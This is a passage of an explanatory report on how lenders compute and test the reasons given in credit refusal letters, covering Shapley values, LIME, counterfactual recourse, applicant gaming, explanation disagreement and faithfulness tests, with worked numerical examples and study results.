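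Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone can miss factors that matter. If a penalty applies when either of two problems is present, and an applicant has both, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would count as a reason under this method. A lender could use Shapley values for the ranking and check separately for any single factor whose correction would make a large difference.

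### Comparing her with people who passed

In October 2026, Sudjianto, a co-author of the Wells Fargo paper, and Burakov tested how much the reference group matters for boosted trees. They simulated credit files with six groups of inputs and set a cut-off that refused the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants. They used B-Shap to compare each refused applicant with 50 real records from just inside the cut-off, and averaged the results. With six groups, each comparison takes only 64 predictions.

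One method drew the 50 people at random from everyone who narrowly passed. The other chose the 50 who most often reached the same endings of the trees as the applicant, and who therefore resembled her in ways that affected the model's output. Switching from the random group to the similar one changed the main reason for 32 per cent of refused applicants.

Other choices mattered far less. When the researchers replaced the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated defaults, and kept the same reference applicants, the main reason stayed the same for 93 per cent. It also stayed the same for at least 94 per cent when they trained the trees with a different program. The files were invented, so the share could be quite different at a real bank. Still, a validator who examines the model closely but accepts the reference group without question is probably overlooking the choice that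 affects the reasons more.

The earlier applicant with a serious delinquency and 53 per cent utilisation comes from this study. The delinquency contributed 1.87 to her log odds when she was compared with the random draw and 0.61 when she was compared with similar people, while the contribution of revolving credit rose from −0.07 to 1.14. The researchers picked her because the change was unusually large.

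Her second-largest contribution against the random draw was 0.40 for the age of her credit file, although her oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers had deliberately built the simulation so that, among people with high utilisation, those with young files were safer. Her long history therefore counted against her. If the bank's letter said only "length of credit history", she would almost certainly conclude that 24 years was too short.

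### Conditional weight of evidence

To find out whether a characteristic is really bad news about a particular applicant, Sudjianto and Burakov use what they call conditional weight of evidence:

conditional weight of evidence = log odds of default given the whole file − log odds given the file without that characteristic.

If people whose files match the applicant's except for card use have a 10 per cent risk, and the applicant's card use raises it to 20 per cent, the odds rise from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25. The conditional weight of evidence is therefore ln 2.25, or 0.81. A positive value here means higher risk, unlike in the scorecard table in the previous section.

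To estimate the figure without the characteristic, the researchers trained a second set of trees to predict the full model's probabilities from the remaining inputs. This was more accurate than training a new model on the defaults themselves, with typical errors of 0.09 to 0.18 for the six groups, compared with 0.15 to 0.21.

Ordinary weight of evidence described individuals much less accurately. It gave people with utilisation below 20 per cent a strongly favourable average of −1.71. The true average, given the rest of the file, was −0.49 for people with established files and −0.12 for those with young ones. Their payment records and enquiries already provided much of the same information as low utilisation.

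Sudjianto and Burakov stress that conditional weight of evidence is not itself an adverse action reason. It measures what a characteristic reveals about default, whereas the letter has to explain the score. It would also produce poor reasons when characteristics overlap. If a file records the same missed payment in two places, each record adds nothing once the other is known, so both get zero and the missed payment is left out of the reasons.

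Conditional weight of evidence could be useful as a check. For the applicant with the 24-year-old file, it was only 0.04 for file age, which suggests that her long history was hardly a warning sign. A validator who saw that value beside a contribution of 0.40 would have good reason to examine the reference group and the model.

### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a prediction with a small linear model that imitates the complex one near the applicant. The program creates many slightly altered versions of her file, asks the complex model to score them, gives the most similar versions the most weight and fits the linear model to the scores. In symbols, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

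*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*),

where *L* is the weighted error of *g* in imitating the complex model *f*, π is the weighting by similarity, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation.

The weighting can change the answer considerably. The two-factor example has only four possible files. If LIME weights them equally, it gives 35 to utilisation and 25 to the missed payment, the same as the Shapley values, but its linear model predicts 62.5 for the applicant instead of 70. If it ignores the file with neither problem, the one least like the applicant's, the coefficients become 50 and 40. These add up to 90, although only 60 points separate her from someone with neither problem, because LIME has counted the joint effect twice. Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular weighting, which Kernel SHAP uses, always produces Shapley values.

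Nair and colleagues reject the use of LIME in refusal letters for a different reason. A linear model that fits well near the applicant may fit badly at the approval line, which could be far away. The problem is worse for tree-based models because their predictions change in steps. If an applicant uses 90 per cent of her credit limit and the nearest step is at 80 per cent, a version of LIME that samples only between 85 and 95 per cent will show no effect from utilisation.

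Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks. It moves in a straight line from the reference applicant to the refused one, changing all the inputs gradually and together. At each point it measures the gradient, or how fast the prediction responds to a small change in each input, and adds up the results:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα.

Here *x* is the applicant, *x*′ is the reference and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant. In the two-factor example, the gradient for utilisation is 20 + 30α, which averages 35. The gradient for the missed payment is 10 + 30α, which averages 25.

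The results match the Shapley values here, but they can differ in models with more complicated curves. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that cubes the sum of two inputs. With inputs of 5 and 1 and a reference of zero, integrated gradients splits the total of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while B-Shap splits it into 170 and 46. Both methods depend on the reference point. Integrated gradients also evaluates the model on applicants who have missed half a payment, and it does not work for boosted trees, because their step-like predictions have no useful gradient.

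### From numbers to a letter

Suppose the bank has computed an applicant's contributions in log odds, and suppose for simplicity that her inputs have no joint effects. It sorts them into groups, adds up each group and matches the groups to reason codes:

| Reason code | Inputs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Balances too high relative to limits | Share of limit used; number of cards over half their limit | 0.30 + 0.26 = 0.56 |
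| Missed payments | Number in the past year; time since the latest | 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50 |
| Too many recent enquiries | Past six months; past year | 0.19 + 0.17 = 0.36 |
| Credit history too short | Age of oldest account | 0.28 |
| Too much instalment debt | Instalment balances | 0.22 |
| None | Income | −0.15 |

Income cannot be a reason because it worked in her favour. If the bank follows the CFPB's advice and stops at four reasons, the letter lists the first four codes, which account for 1.70 of the 1.92 that counted against her.

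Without grouping, the four largest inputs would have been missed payments, share of limit used, age of oldest account and cards over half their limit. The letter would have mentioned card use twice, left out enquiries, and listed missed payments first instead of high balances.

How the bank groups the inputs affects which reasons it gives. A group with eight inputs has more chances to gain points than a group with one, so a broad category such as "credit history" could be the first reason in almost every letter. It is safer to set the groups before seeing any results and to combine inputs only if they measure the same thing.

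When inputs have joint effects, adding up their separate contributions gives the wrong total for the group. The bank has to replace the whole group at once and recalculate, as the Wells Fargo researchers did. For their riskier applicant, the contributions of the two inputs about balances added up to −0.17 when calculated separately, but came to −0.33 when calculated as a group.

A group's total also does not show which input to name. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a large total for revolving credit could come from a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation. The bank must compare the applicant's values with those of the reference group before it chooses a code. It should also check whether the applicant's value is higher or lower, since the code "credit history too short" would be false for the woman with the 24-year-old file.

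The fourth and fifth reasons in the table differ by only 0.06, and retraining the model could easily reverse them. For *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 boosted models that differed only in their random starting numbers, and found that the consistency of an input's rank depended on how important the input was. In a case this close, the bank could give all five reasons.

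## What would the customer have to change to get a different answer?

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the applicant's inputs that would have produced a different decision, for example "if you had owed $2,000 less on your cards, we would have approved you". An applicant who learns only that her card balances and missed payments counted most against her doesn't know how much debt she would have to pay off to get the loan. The EU's Court of Justice suggested that counterfactual explanations could satisfy the GDPR.

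### Finding the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned this idea into a calculation. Let *x* be the applicant's inputs, *f* the finished model and *y*′ the score she needs. The program looks for the inputs *x*′ that solve

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The first term penalises missing the required score, and the second penalises moving away from the applicant's real file. The program finds the best *x*′, raises λ to increase the first penalty, and repeats until the result is close enough to the target. It starts from several random points because a single search can get stuck on a poor answer. The bank can offer the different answers as alternatives.

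For the distance *d*, the researchers suggest

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between people's values for input *k* and the median. Dividing by it puts dollars and years on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change a few inputs and leave the rest alone, which are easier to follow than thirty small adjustments. Standard optimisers need a model with useful gradients, so a lender with boosted trees has to search in another way.

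### Advice a person can follow

The formula can suggest changes that an applicant can't make, such as being ten years younger. When Wachter and colleagues tried it on a neural network that predicted American law students' grades, some of the answers for black students changed their race. Those answers are useless as advice, but they are good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. An answer that doesn't change race doesn't show that the prediction was independent of race, because it covers only some of the inputs that affect the prediction.

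Later researchers therefore added constraints. The program may change only inputs that the applicant can influence, and only in possible directions. The resulting combination of inputs also has to stay close to those found among real people, so the program can't recommend a mortgage to someone with no recorded address. Even a short, plausible answer may be impractical. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives the example of telling someone with only a high school diploma to get a master's degree.

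The hardest constraint to meet is that the suggested changes must respect cause and effect. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) object in *Algorithmic Recourse* that people learn from counterfactuals "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". Suppose a lender gives one point per $1,000 of income and four points per year in the current job, and requires 70. An applicant who earns $50,000 and has held her job for three years scores 62, so the counterfactual explanation is that she would be approved if she earned $8,000 more. If she changes jobs to earn that much, she loses her twelve points for time in the job and scores 58. If she stays another year and gets a $4,000 raise, she scores 70.

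*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) uses the same two inputs to make this point. Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the action that would be easiest for the customer, taking its side effects into account, instead of the nearest set of inputs. To do that, a lender needs a model of how jobs, incomes and debts affect one another, which is much harder to build than a model that predicts default.

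### Two answers and no ranking

In the two-factor model from the previous section, an applicant with high card utilisation and a recent missed payment has a risk of 70. Suppose the bank approves anyone at 40 or below. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the bank lowered that cutoff to 25.

| What changes | Risk | Limit of 40 | Limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | Refused | Refused |
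| Utilisation only | 20 | Approved | Approved |
| Missed payment only | 30 | Approved | Refused |
| Both | 10 | Approved | Approved |

With a limit of 40, either change is enough, and each involves one input. Both meet the definition equally well, but the applicant may prefer to pay down a card, since she can't remove a missed payment from her record unless it was recorded in error.

The Shapley values of 35 for utilisation and 25 for the missed payment rank the two factors, but they are the same whichever limit the bank uses. A letter based on them would list both factors without telling her that fixing one might be enough. With the lower limit, she could get a wrongly recorded missed payment removed, apply again and still be refused, even though the first letter was accurate.

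A counterfactual has the opposite weakness. If the bank tells her only to reduce her card balance, she may never learn about the missed payment, which could be somebody else's. Barocas and colleagues describe principal reasons as a justification of the decision and counterfactuals as practical guidance. They warn that a program looking for the easiest change could hide that a decision depended largely on something like race. An American lender that sent only the counterfactual would also risk leaving out a principal reason, which Regulation B forbids, but it could send both.

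### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind both kinds of explanation. One is that a change in an input corresponds to an action, which was false for the woman who changed jobs.

The program also assumes that the lender's data show how far apart two values really are. It calculates distance by dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation among the lender's customers. Suppose an applicant could pass by earning $9,000 more or by cutting her credit card utilisation by 30 percentage points. If the deviations are $12,000 and 20 points, the distances are 0.75 and 1.5, so the program recommends earning more. At a lender whose customers have more similar incomes, with a deviation of $5,000, the distance for earning more is 1.8, so the program recommends paying down the cards. Neither distance measures the money, effort or time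 she would need, which differ from person to person.

The advice also assumes that the customer can change the model's inputs without affecting anything else in her life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance will not stay in her old one to improve a credit score. An applicant who is told only to raise her income may change jobs to do so, without knowing that length of employment also counts.

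Finally, the advice assumes that the model is stable, that raising a favourable input further never hurts the applicant, and that the lender can only say yes or no. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waits until the fifth year to reapply could be refused again. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an applicant whom the bank advises to raise her account balance to $14,000. She would assume that $15,000 would also be enough, but with a complex model she could be wrong. A monotonic constraint, which prevents a higher balance from counting against her, would make her right as long as her other inputs stayed the same.

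The bank that refused a car loan at 7 per cent interest would have lent at 12 per cent, so its decision was not a simple yes or no. When it advises the customer on what to change, it has to decide which loan the advice is for. Barocas and colleagues point out that it could choose the loan that earns it the most.

A bank could avoid some of these problems by offering several answers or a website where applicants try out changes. But each extra answer reveals more of the model, which lenders generally want to keep secret. The bank could instead ask about an applicant's health, family and plans to tailor its advice, but few people would want their lender to know all that.

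### Does the advice still work when she reapplies?

An applicant may need a year to pay off her cards, and by then the bank may have retrained its model. Wachter and colleagues argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, which the lender must keep even if the model has changed. This would protect the applicant, but in a recession it could oblige the bank to lend to people it now expects to default. A promise with an expiry date might be a workable compromise.

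Advice can fail even if the model stays the same. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) added artificial trends to loan data, including a trend in income, and kept the model fixed. Advice from the ordinary methods worked in 78 to 92 per cent of cases when applicants acted at step 50 of the simulation, depending on the method and its settings, but in only 7 to 39 per cent at step 100. A method that forecast the trend still succeeded in 72 per cent of cases at step 100, though its results varied widely between runs. On another data set, no method's success rate fell by more than 11 percentage points, so the loan figures reflect the strength of the simulated trends more than what a real borrower should expect.

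Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, studied retraining on 39 data sets, including Taiwanese credit cards and home-equity credit. They tested methods that add a safety margin by asking the applicant to change more than the current model requires. Advice with a larger margin more often remained valid after retraining, but it also tended to widen the gap between demographic groups in how much their members had to change. Retrained models agree most about applicants who resemble the many people with good outcomes in past data, and those people mostly belong to the majority.

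The researchers suggest that the lender should share the burden. Retraining can produce many models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals. If each has a probability *p* of accepting an applicant who followed the advice, the chance that at least one of *k* independently drawn models accepts her is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each of three models independently has a 60 per cent chance of keeping a customer's advice valid, the chance that at least one will do so is 93.6 per cent. However, the bank can use only one model for everybody, and a model that keeps one customer's advice valid may invalidate another's. In the tests, choosing the best of 10 or 100 models kept more of the advice valid, mainly where about half of it would otherwise have failed, but some often still failed. The tests trained both the old and new models on random halves of the same data, so they did not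 cover a change in the economy.

### Will applicants game the model?

Lenders worry that applicants who know which inputs raise their score will change them without becoming any more likely to repay. This risk depends on what the inputs measure. Suppose a model has learned that people who apply from a laptop default less often than people who apply from a phone. If the bank tells rejected applicants this, they can borrow a laptop without changing their finances. Paying off a debt does make them more likely to repay, because it lowers their monthly payments and leaves more money for the new loan.

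Gaming eventually hurts applicants too. Once enough of them have borrowed laptops, the device no longer predicts repayment, and the retrained model no longer raises their scores for it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a model that predicted first-year college grades from one cause of good grades and one effect of them. After applicants followed standard counterfactual advice, which targeted the effect, retraining cut their acceptance rate by nearly 80 per cent. When the advice targeted the cause, the rate did not change. The experiment deliberately made the effect easier to change, so it shows how badly such advice can fail but doesn't measure how often that happens. The paper also proves that advice about causes can fail if the model relies on effects.

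They recommend that firms advise only changes that make the applicant better qualified. Many credit inputs can also be improved in ways that don't. For example, an applicant can lower her credit utilisation by repaying $2,000, or by getting a higher limit while owing the same amount. The bank can discourage the second by telling her to repay $2,000 rather than to lower her utilisation.

However, an American lender can't prevent gaming by omitting the laptop from the notice. If the laptop was a principal reason for the refusal, the notice has to include it. This gives lenders a good reason to leave easily faked inputs out of their models.

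### What people do with explanations

People generally see counterfactuals as more actionable than lists of important inputs, according to studies cited in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026). Experiments that measured what people did with counterfactuals have had less favourable results.

In Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos's *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), participants acted as career counsellors for students whom a firm had rejected for an internship. They read a rejection letter with either reason codes or a counterfactual, then chose courses for the student to take before reapplying. Acceptance rates were similar for the two explanations. But the program that generated the explanations did not account for the course timetable. When the timetable made the recommended courses slow to complete, students whose counsellors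 had read the counterfactual were accepted later than those whose counsellors had read reason codes.

Showing how much each input mattered did not work significantly better than plain reason codes. Offering two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate, but when the timetable was awkward, students were still accepted later than with reason codes. Even so, participants liked reason codes least in all three experiments. Borrowers also have circumstances that a bank doesn't know about, such as childcare that rules out extra shifts, so the result may well apply to credit too.

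Smaller studies give a mixed picture:

| Study | Participants and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) | People judging loan applications with AI help | Lower understanding of counterfactuals than of feature-based explanations (*p* = 0.015) |
| *Show Me How* (2025) | 34 non-experts using a chatbot that explained counterfactuals | 82% completed a task about justifying the decision, 94% one about how to change it and 88% a what-if task |
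| *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* | 41 people in credit scenarios over two days | Led to a proposed two-stage account of choice, based on whether a change is acceptable and how large it is |

Contesting a decision is a different skill from planning a new application. In *Credit where credit is due*, a study for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) paid 8,860 adults to judge whether an algorithm had decided five invented credit applications correctly. Each participant saw one of four explanations, none of them counterfactual: all the data available to the algorithm, only the important inputs, both, or both plus the exact decision rule.

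The plain overview of the data worked best on average. It helped people notice when the algorithm had ignored something relevant, but made them worse at spotting incorrect data, possibly because they had more to read. People who saw more of the algorithm's workings felt more confident but made worse judgments on average. A bank that chooses its letters by asking customers whether they find them helpful could therefore easily choose one that leads to worse judgments.

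All these participants worked with invented cases or other people's applications, and there is little evidence from real refusal notices. Belton and colleagues note a lack of research on explanations in financial services. Banks hold records of people who apply again after a refusal, but De Toni and colleagues say these are usually proprietary. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often borrowers who followed the suggestions in their refusal letters later got the loan.

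## Do the computed reasons describe the model truthfully?

A bank can check its default predictions by waiting to see who repays, but nothing an applicant does later will show whether her card balances or her missed payments counted most against her. If the bank uses a scorecard, it can compare the reasons in its letter to her with the points for each factor. The calculation in a model with 500 boosted trees contains no list of reasons, so the bank can repeat all of it and still have nothing to compare the letter with.

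Shapley values always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and for her reference point, but Sudjianto and Burakov point out that this doesn't show that the bank chose a suitable reference. To test an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model did for a particular input, researchers change the input and check whether the model responds as the explanation implies.

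### Three tests, three winners

Infidelity measures how well an attribution predicts the effect of changing inputs. The tester changes some inputs, works out what the attribution implies for the score, and compares that with what happens:

infidelity = average of (implied change − actual change)².

A perfect attribution scores zero. The other two tests consider only which inputs the explanation names. Sufficiency measures whether those inputs are enough to produce the score:

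sufficiency = score for the whole file − score when only the named inputs keep the applicant's values.

A low figure is good, because it means the score hardly moves when everything else changes. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score depends on the named inputs:

comprehensiveness = score for the whole file − score when the named inputs take reference values.

A high figure is good here. Shanklin and colleagues built a small model for which a different explanation scores best on each of the three tests. The version below uses credit inputs in place of their abstract ones. The applicant's risk score is 20. Replacing only utilisation lowers it by 12, only missed payments by 3, only enquiries by 2 and only the short history by 1.

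| Points credited (utilisation, missed payments, enquiries, history) | Two inputs named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Utilisation, missed payments | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Missed payments, enquiries | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Enquiries, history | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The explanation in the top row predicts the effect of every single change perfectly, but it does worst on sufficiency because utilisation and missed payments produce a score of only 1 without the other two inputs. A bank could defend any of the three explanations if it picked its test after seeing the results.

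### Different methods give different reasons

Explanation methods also conflict with one another. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84 per cent of the data scientists interviewed said they ran into such conflicts in their daily work.

More recent results are similar. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model with 17 inputs. Their lists of the ten most important inputs had eight in common, but two random lists of ten would share about six. LIME's most important input, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. These rankings covered the model's overall behaviour, so they do not show how often an individual applicant would have received different reasons from the two methods.

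One response is to train the model so that the explanation methods agree more, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. A lender would then have fewer discrepancies to explain to its validators, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

A lender could also abuse disagreement between methods by running several and sending the applicant whichever list of reasons looks most innocent. The applicant would have no way of knowing that the other lists existed.

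### Retraining can change the reasons

Lin and Wang trained their 100 boosted models on 2005 records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts. The models differed only in their random seeds and were almost equally accurate, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. For each model, the researchers ranked 79 inputs by the total size of their SHAP values across all accounts.

The rankings agreed closely overall, with a Kendall's W of 0.98 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. But an input showing whether the customer was using revolving credit in August 2005 had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

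The high overall figure is partly due to inputs that hardly matter. For example, the input for a payment eight months late in April applied to only two of 30,000 accounts and ranked last in all 100 models. Inputs like this raise the agreement without making any customer's reasons more reliable. The study did not compare the reasons for individual customers, which could be more or less stable than the overall ranking.

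SHAP may have described each of the 100 models accurately even though their rankings differed, because a faithful explanation should change when the model does. But the random seed could determine whether the applicant's letter mentions her revolving credit, and she may spend a year fixing something that would have had little weight in an equally accurate model.

LIME and Kernel SHAP can also give different reasons for the same model and applicant, because they rely on random samples. A bank can measure that variation by running the method twice.

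### A discriminatory model can look innocent

The discussion so far has assumed an honest lender, but a dishonest one could hide what its model relies on. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a disguised model that sorted German loan applicants by gender alone. LIME ranked a harmless input, loan payments relative to income, first for 91 per cent of the test applicants. A version aimed at SHAP moved gender out of first place for 85 per cent.

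LIME and SHAP can be deceived because both test a model on artificial applicants, many of whom look unlike any real person. A model can therefore treat real people one way and artificial ones another. The version built to deceive LIME made the same decisions as the openly discriminatory model for every test applicant. The version built to deceive SHAP matched that model for only 80 per cent of them, so deceiving SHAP meant changing some of the discriminatory model's decisions.

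Researchers were still working on defences when *SHLIME* (2025) examined the same attacks. A model that decides by gender will produce very different results for real men and women, whatever its explanations show. A supervisor could therefore expose it without those defences, by comparing the results or reading the code. The disguise is most dangerous when an outsider can only query the model and look at its explanations, as is often the case for a bank that buys its model from a vendor.

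### What an attribution cannot reveal

An honest lender can draw the wrong conclusion even from a perfectly computed attribution. Suppose two models score applicants on card utilisation alone. The reference applicant uses 10 per cent of her limit and the refused applicant uses 50 per cent.

| Card utilisation | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (reference) | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | 25 | 40 |
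| 50% (refused applicant) | 30 | 30 |
| 60% | 35 | 20 |

Utilisation has a Shapley value of 20 in both models, which is the difference in predicted risk between the two applicants. If the refused applicant cuts her utilisation to 40 per cent, her risk falls by 5 in model A but rises by 10 in model B. She cannot work out from the Shapley value alone whether the cut would lower or raise her risk.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Suppose someone uses an attribution to judge whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the output. Let *a* be her chance of being right, in the worst case, when the output rises, and *b* the same chance when it falls. Then

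*a* + *b* ≤ 1,

which she could achieve by tossing a coin. The result covers every method whose attributions add up to the difference from the reference and which treats each input separately when the model does. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify.

The theorem requires two conditions. First, some of the reference data must lie outside the small range of changes in question, which is nearly always true. Second, the model must belong to a family flexible enough to take almost any shape outside that range, as neural networks can. The theorem does not apply to linear models, where the attribution gives the right direction. The predictions of boosted trees change in steps, so these models do not meet the second condition exactly, but a bank could build both models in the table out of small steps.

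A monotonic constraint rules out model B, because it prevents predicted risk from falling as utilisation rises. The bank would then know that cutting utilisation would not raise the applicant's predicted risk. It still could not tell from the attribution whether a small cut would help, since the risk might be flat around 50 per cent utilisation.

These are worst cases, and the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tables of data, including one on credit approval, and three sets of images. They changed inputs by up to a tenth of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the model's output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tables, though not reliably.

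They suggest skipping the attribution and querying the model repeatedly instead. If a randomly chosen query has a 5 per cent chance of exposing an effect, 100 queries have a 99.4 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of exposing it. Testing combinations of inputs takes many more queries. In one of their examples, with ten inputs, about 20,000 queries gave a detection rate of over 90 per cent. A bank that owns its model can run that many, but one that pays a vendor for each score may not be able to afford them.

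### Tests of commercial tools

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, tested explanation tools that lenders can buy. Five companies each named the four inputs that counted most against each of 3,000 rejected credit card applicants. The researchers also tested four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. All the tools explained the same models, which were trained on American credit bureau records.

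The researchers didn't know the model's true reasons, so they used two tests. First, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the rejected person on the four named inputs. If the model accepted many of these people, something else must have caused the refusal. Second, they changed the four inputs, usually in the applicant's favour, and recorded how many applicants the model would then approve. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four inputs chosen at random.

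| How the four inputs were chosen | Complex models: matching applicants accepted | Complex models: approved after changes | Logistic regression: matching applicants accepted | Logistic regression: approved after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

SHAP worked well on the complex models when the tools used it properly. It also beat a harder benchmark, in which the researchers changed the inputs most correlated with the named ones. LIME was hardly better than chance on complex models, though it did well on logistic regression when the researchers changed the inputs.

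Part of the difference arose because some tools ranked inputs by the absolute size of their contribution, so an input that had helped the applicant could appear among the reasons for refusing her. With one SHAP tool that did this, the share of matching applicants who were accepted rose to 24 per cent. Two of the three LIME tools ranked inputs the same way, so the comparison is probably somewhat unfair to LIME.

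Bilodeau and colleagues found SHAP near random guessing and LIME sometimes better. This looks like the opposite of Blattner and colleagues' result because the two groups tested different things. Blattner and colleagues mainly tested whether the named inputs set rejected applicants apart from accepted ones, which is close to what an American notice has to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the methods could tell what a small change in an input would do, which matters more for advice about reapplying. A lender could therefore reasonably use SHAP for the notice, but should not use it to tell the applicant that a slightly lower balance will help.

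Even the good tools often selected different inputs. For the complex models, two tools that used SHAP's largest positive values had an average of 1.8 of the four inputs in common, compared with 2.4 for logistic regression. Two LIME tools had 0.3 in common. Much of the disagreement came from near-duplicate inputs, such as payments 30 days late and payments 60 days late. When the researchers sorted the inputs into 14 categories, agreement between the SHAP tools rose to 2.25 out of four. Even with this grouping, two letters that both pass the tests can differ in almost half of their reasons.

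The tools were much worse at finding a way to approval within a year. Following their suggestions would have got 80 per cent of the rejected applicants approved under logistic regression, but only 36 per cent under the boosted trees. The most successful tool for the boosted trees would have got 98 per cent approved, but it suggested an average of 235 changes per applicant, which is too many to be useful.

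The data provider required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs from the companies, so the study could not test how lenders turn inputs into reason codes. Even if a tool found the right inputs, the lender could still describe them badly. The researchers also kept the companies' results anonymous, so a lender cannot use the study to choose a product, though it can copy the tests. The products have probably changed since 2023 as well.

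### Which choices do the notice rules settle?

In November 2026, Shanklin and colleagues proposed a reason why faithfulness tests conflict. To call an explanation accurate, a tester has to decide what it implies about the model, which comparisons would test that, and how to combine the results. For example, calling a list of four inputs "faithful" might mean that the score depends on them or that they are enough to produce it.

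The researchers rewrote eight published tests in a common form to show where they differ. All eight judge an explanation's accuracy by the model's outputs, but each measures a different quantity. If this is right, measuring more precisely will not end the disagreement. Someone has to decide what the explanation is for, and in American lending the law partly does so.

The paper's case study is Wells Fargo's procedure, which uses Baseline Shapley to choose the reasons for a letter. The paper derives the faithfulness test that this procedure implies. The tester replaces many combinations of factors with reference values and checks whether the score falls further when the replaced factors include more of the letter's reasons. The reasons that the procedure picks always get the best possible result on this test, so a bank that validated its letters this way would learn nothing from the result.

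The rules give some guidance on the reference point. Shanklin and colleagues prefer one near the approval line, citing the commentary's comparison with people who just passed and the law's educational purpose, since a nearby reference shows the applicant where she fell short. Their argument is persuasive as a matter of good practice, but a lender that uses the commentary's other comparison group, all applicants, is not breaking the rules.

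The rules give almost no guidance on joint effects. Dividing them equally avoids counting the same points twice, but the resulting ranking makes sense only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the score difference. The commentary does not say that, and the ban on omitting a principal reason does not help to identify one. Equal division can also work against the law's purpose of helping people correct errors, as in the earlier example, where the letter left out a utilisation figure that might have been wrong. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement rule or settle how to assess and combine the comparisons.

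Comprehensiveness is closer to the legal duty than sufficiency is. The rules require the "principal" reasons, meaning the main ones and not all of them, so a lawful letter can do badly on sufficiency when the model has hundreds of inputs. But if the bank replaces every input named in the letter and the score hardly moves, the letter has probably left out a principal reason.

### What a lender can do

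Before launch, the bank can retrain its model with, say, 20 different seeds, explain the same refused applicants each time and count how often their reasons change. Lin and Wang advise lenders to scrutinize an unstable input further before using it in customer explanations. The bank has to do this before it chooses its model, because once the model is in use, the letter must give the reasons that counted in that model, including any that would not have appeared with another seed. If too many reasons depend on the seed, the bank can merge overlapping inputs or drop some of them.

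A bank can also make the model easier to explain accurately. If it sorts the inputs into a few groups, it can compute Baseline Shapley exactly instead of estimating it by sampling. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, and that attributions to groups can succeed. Monotonic constraints keep the direction of each reason predictable. These steps do not justify the choice of reference applicants, and Sudjianto and Burakov do not check whether combining one person's debts with another's payment history produces a plausible applicant. A bank that uses an interpretable model avoids most of these problems.

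Finally, the bank can test whether the reasons in its letters match the model. For a sample of refused applicants, it can replace the inputs behind the stated reasons with those of people who narrowly passed, and measure how far the score falls. It should change related inputs together, and repeat the test with randomly chosen inputs and with inputs closely correlated with the named ones. If changing these other inputs lowers the score just as much, the stated reasons are not the main ones.

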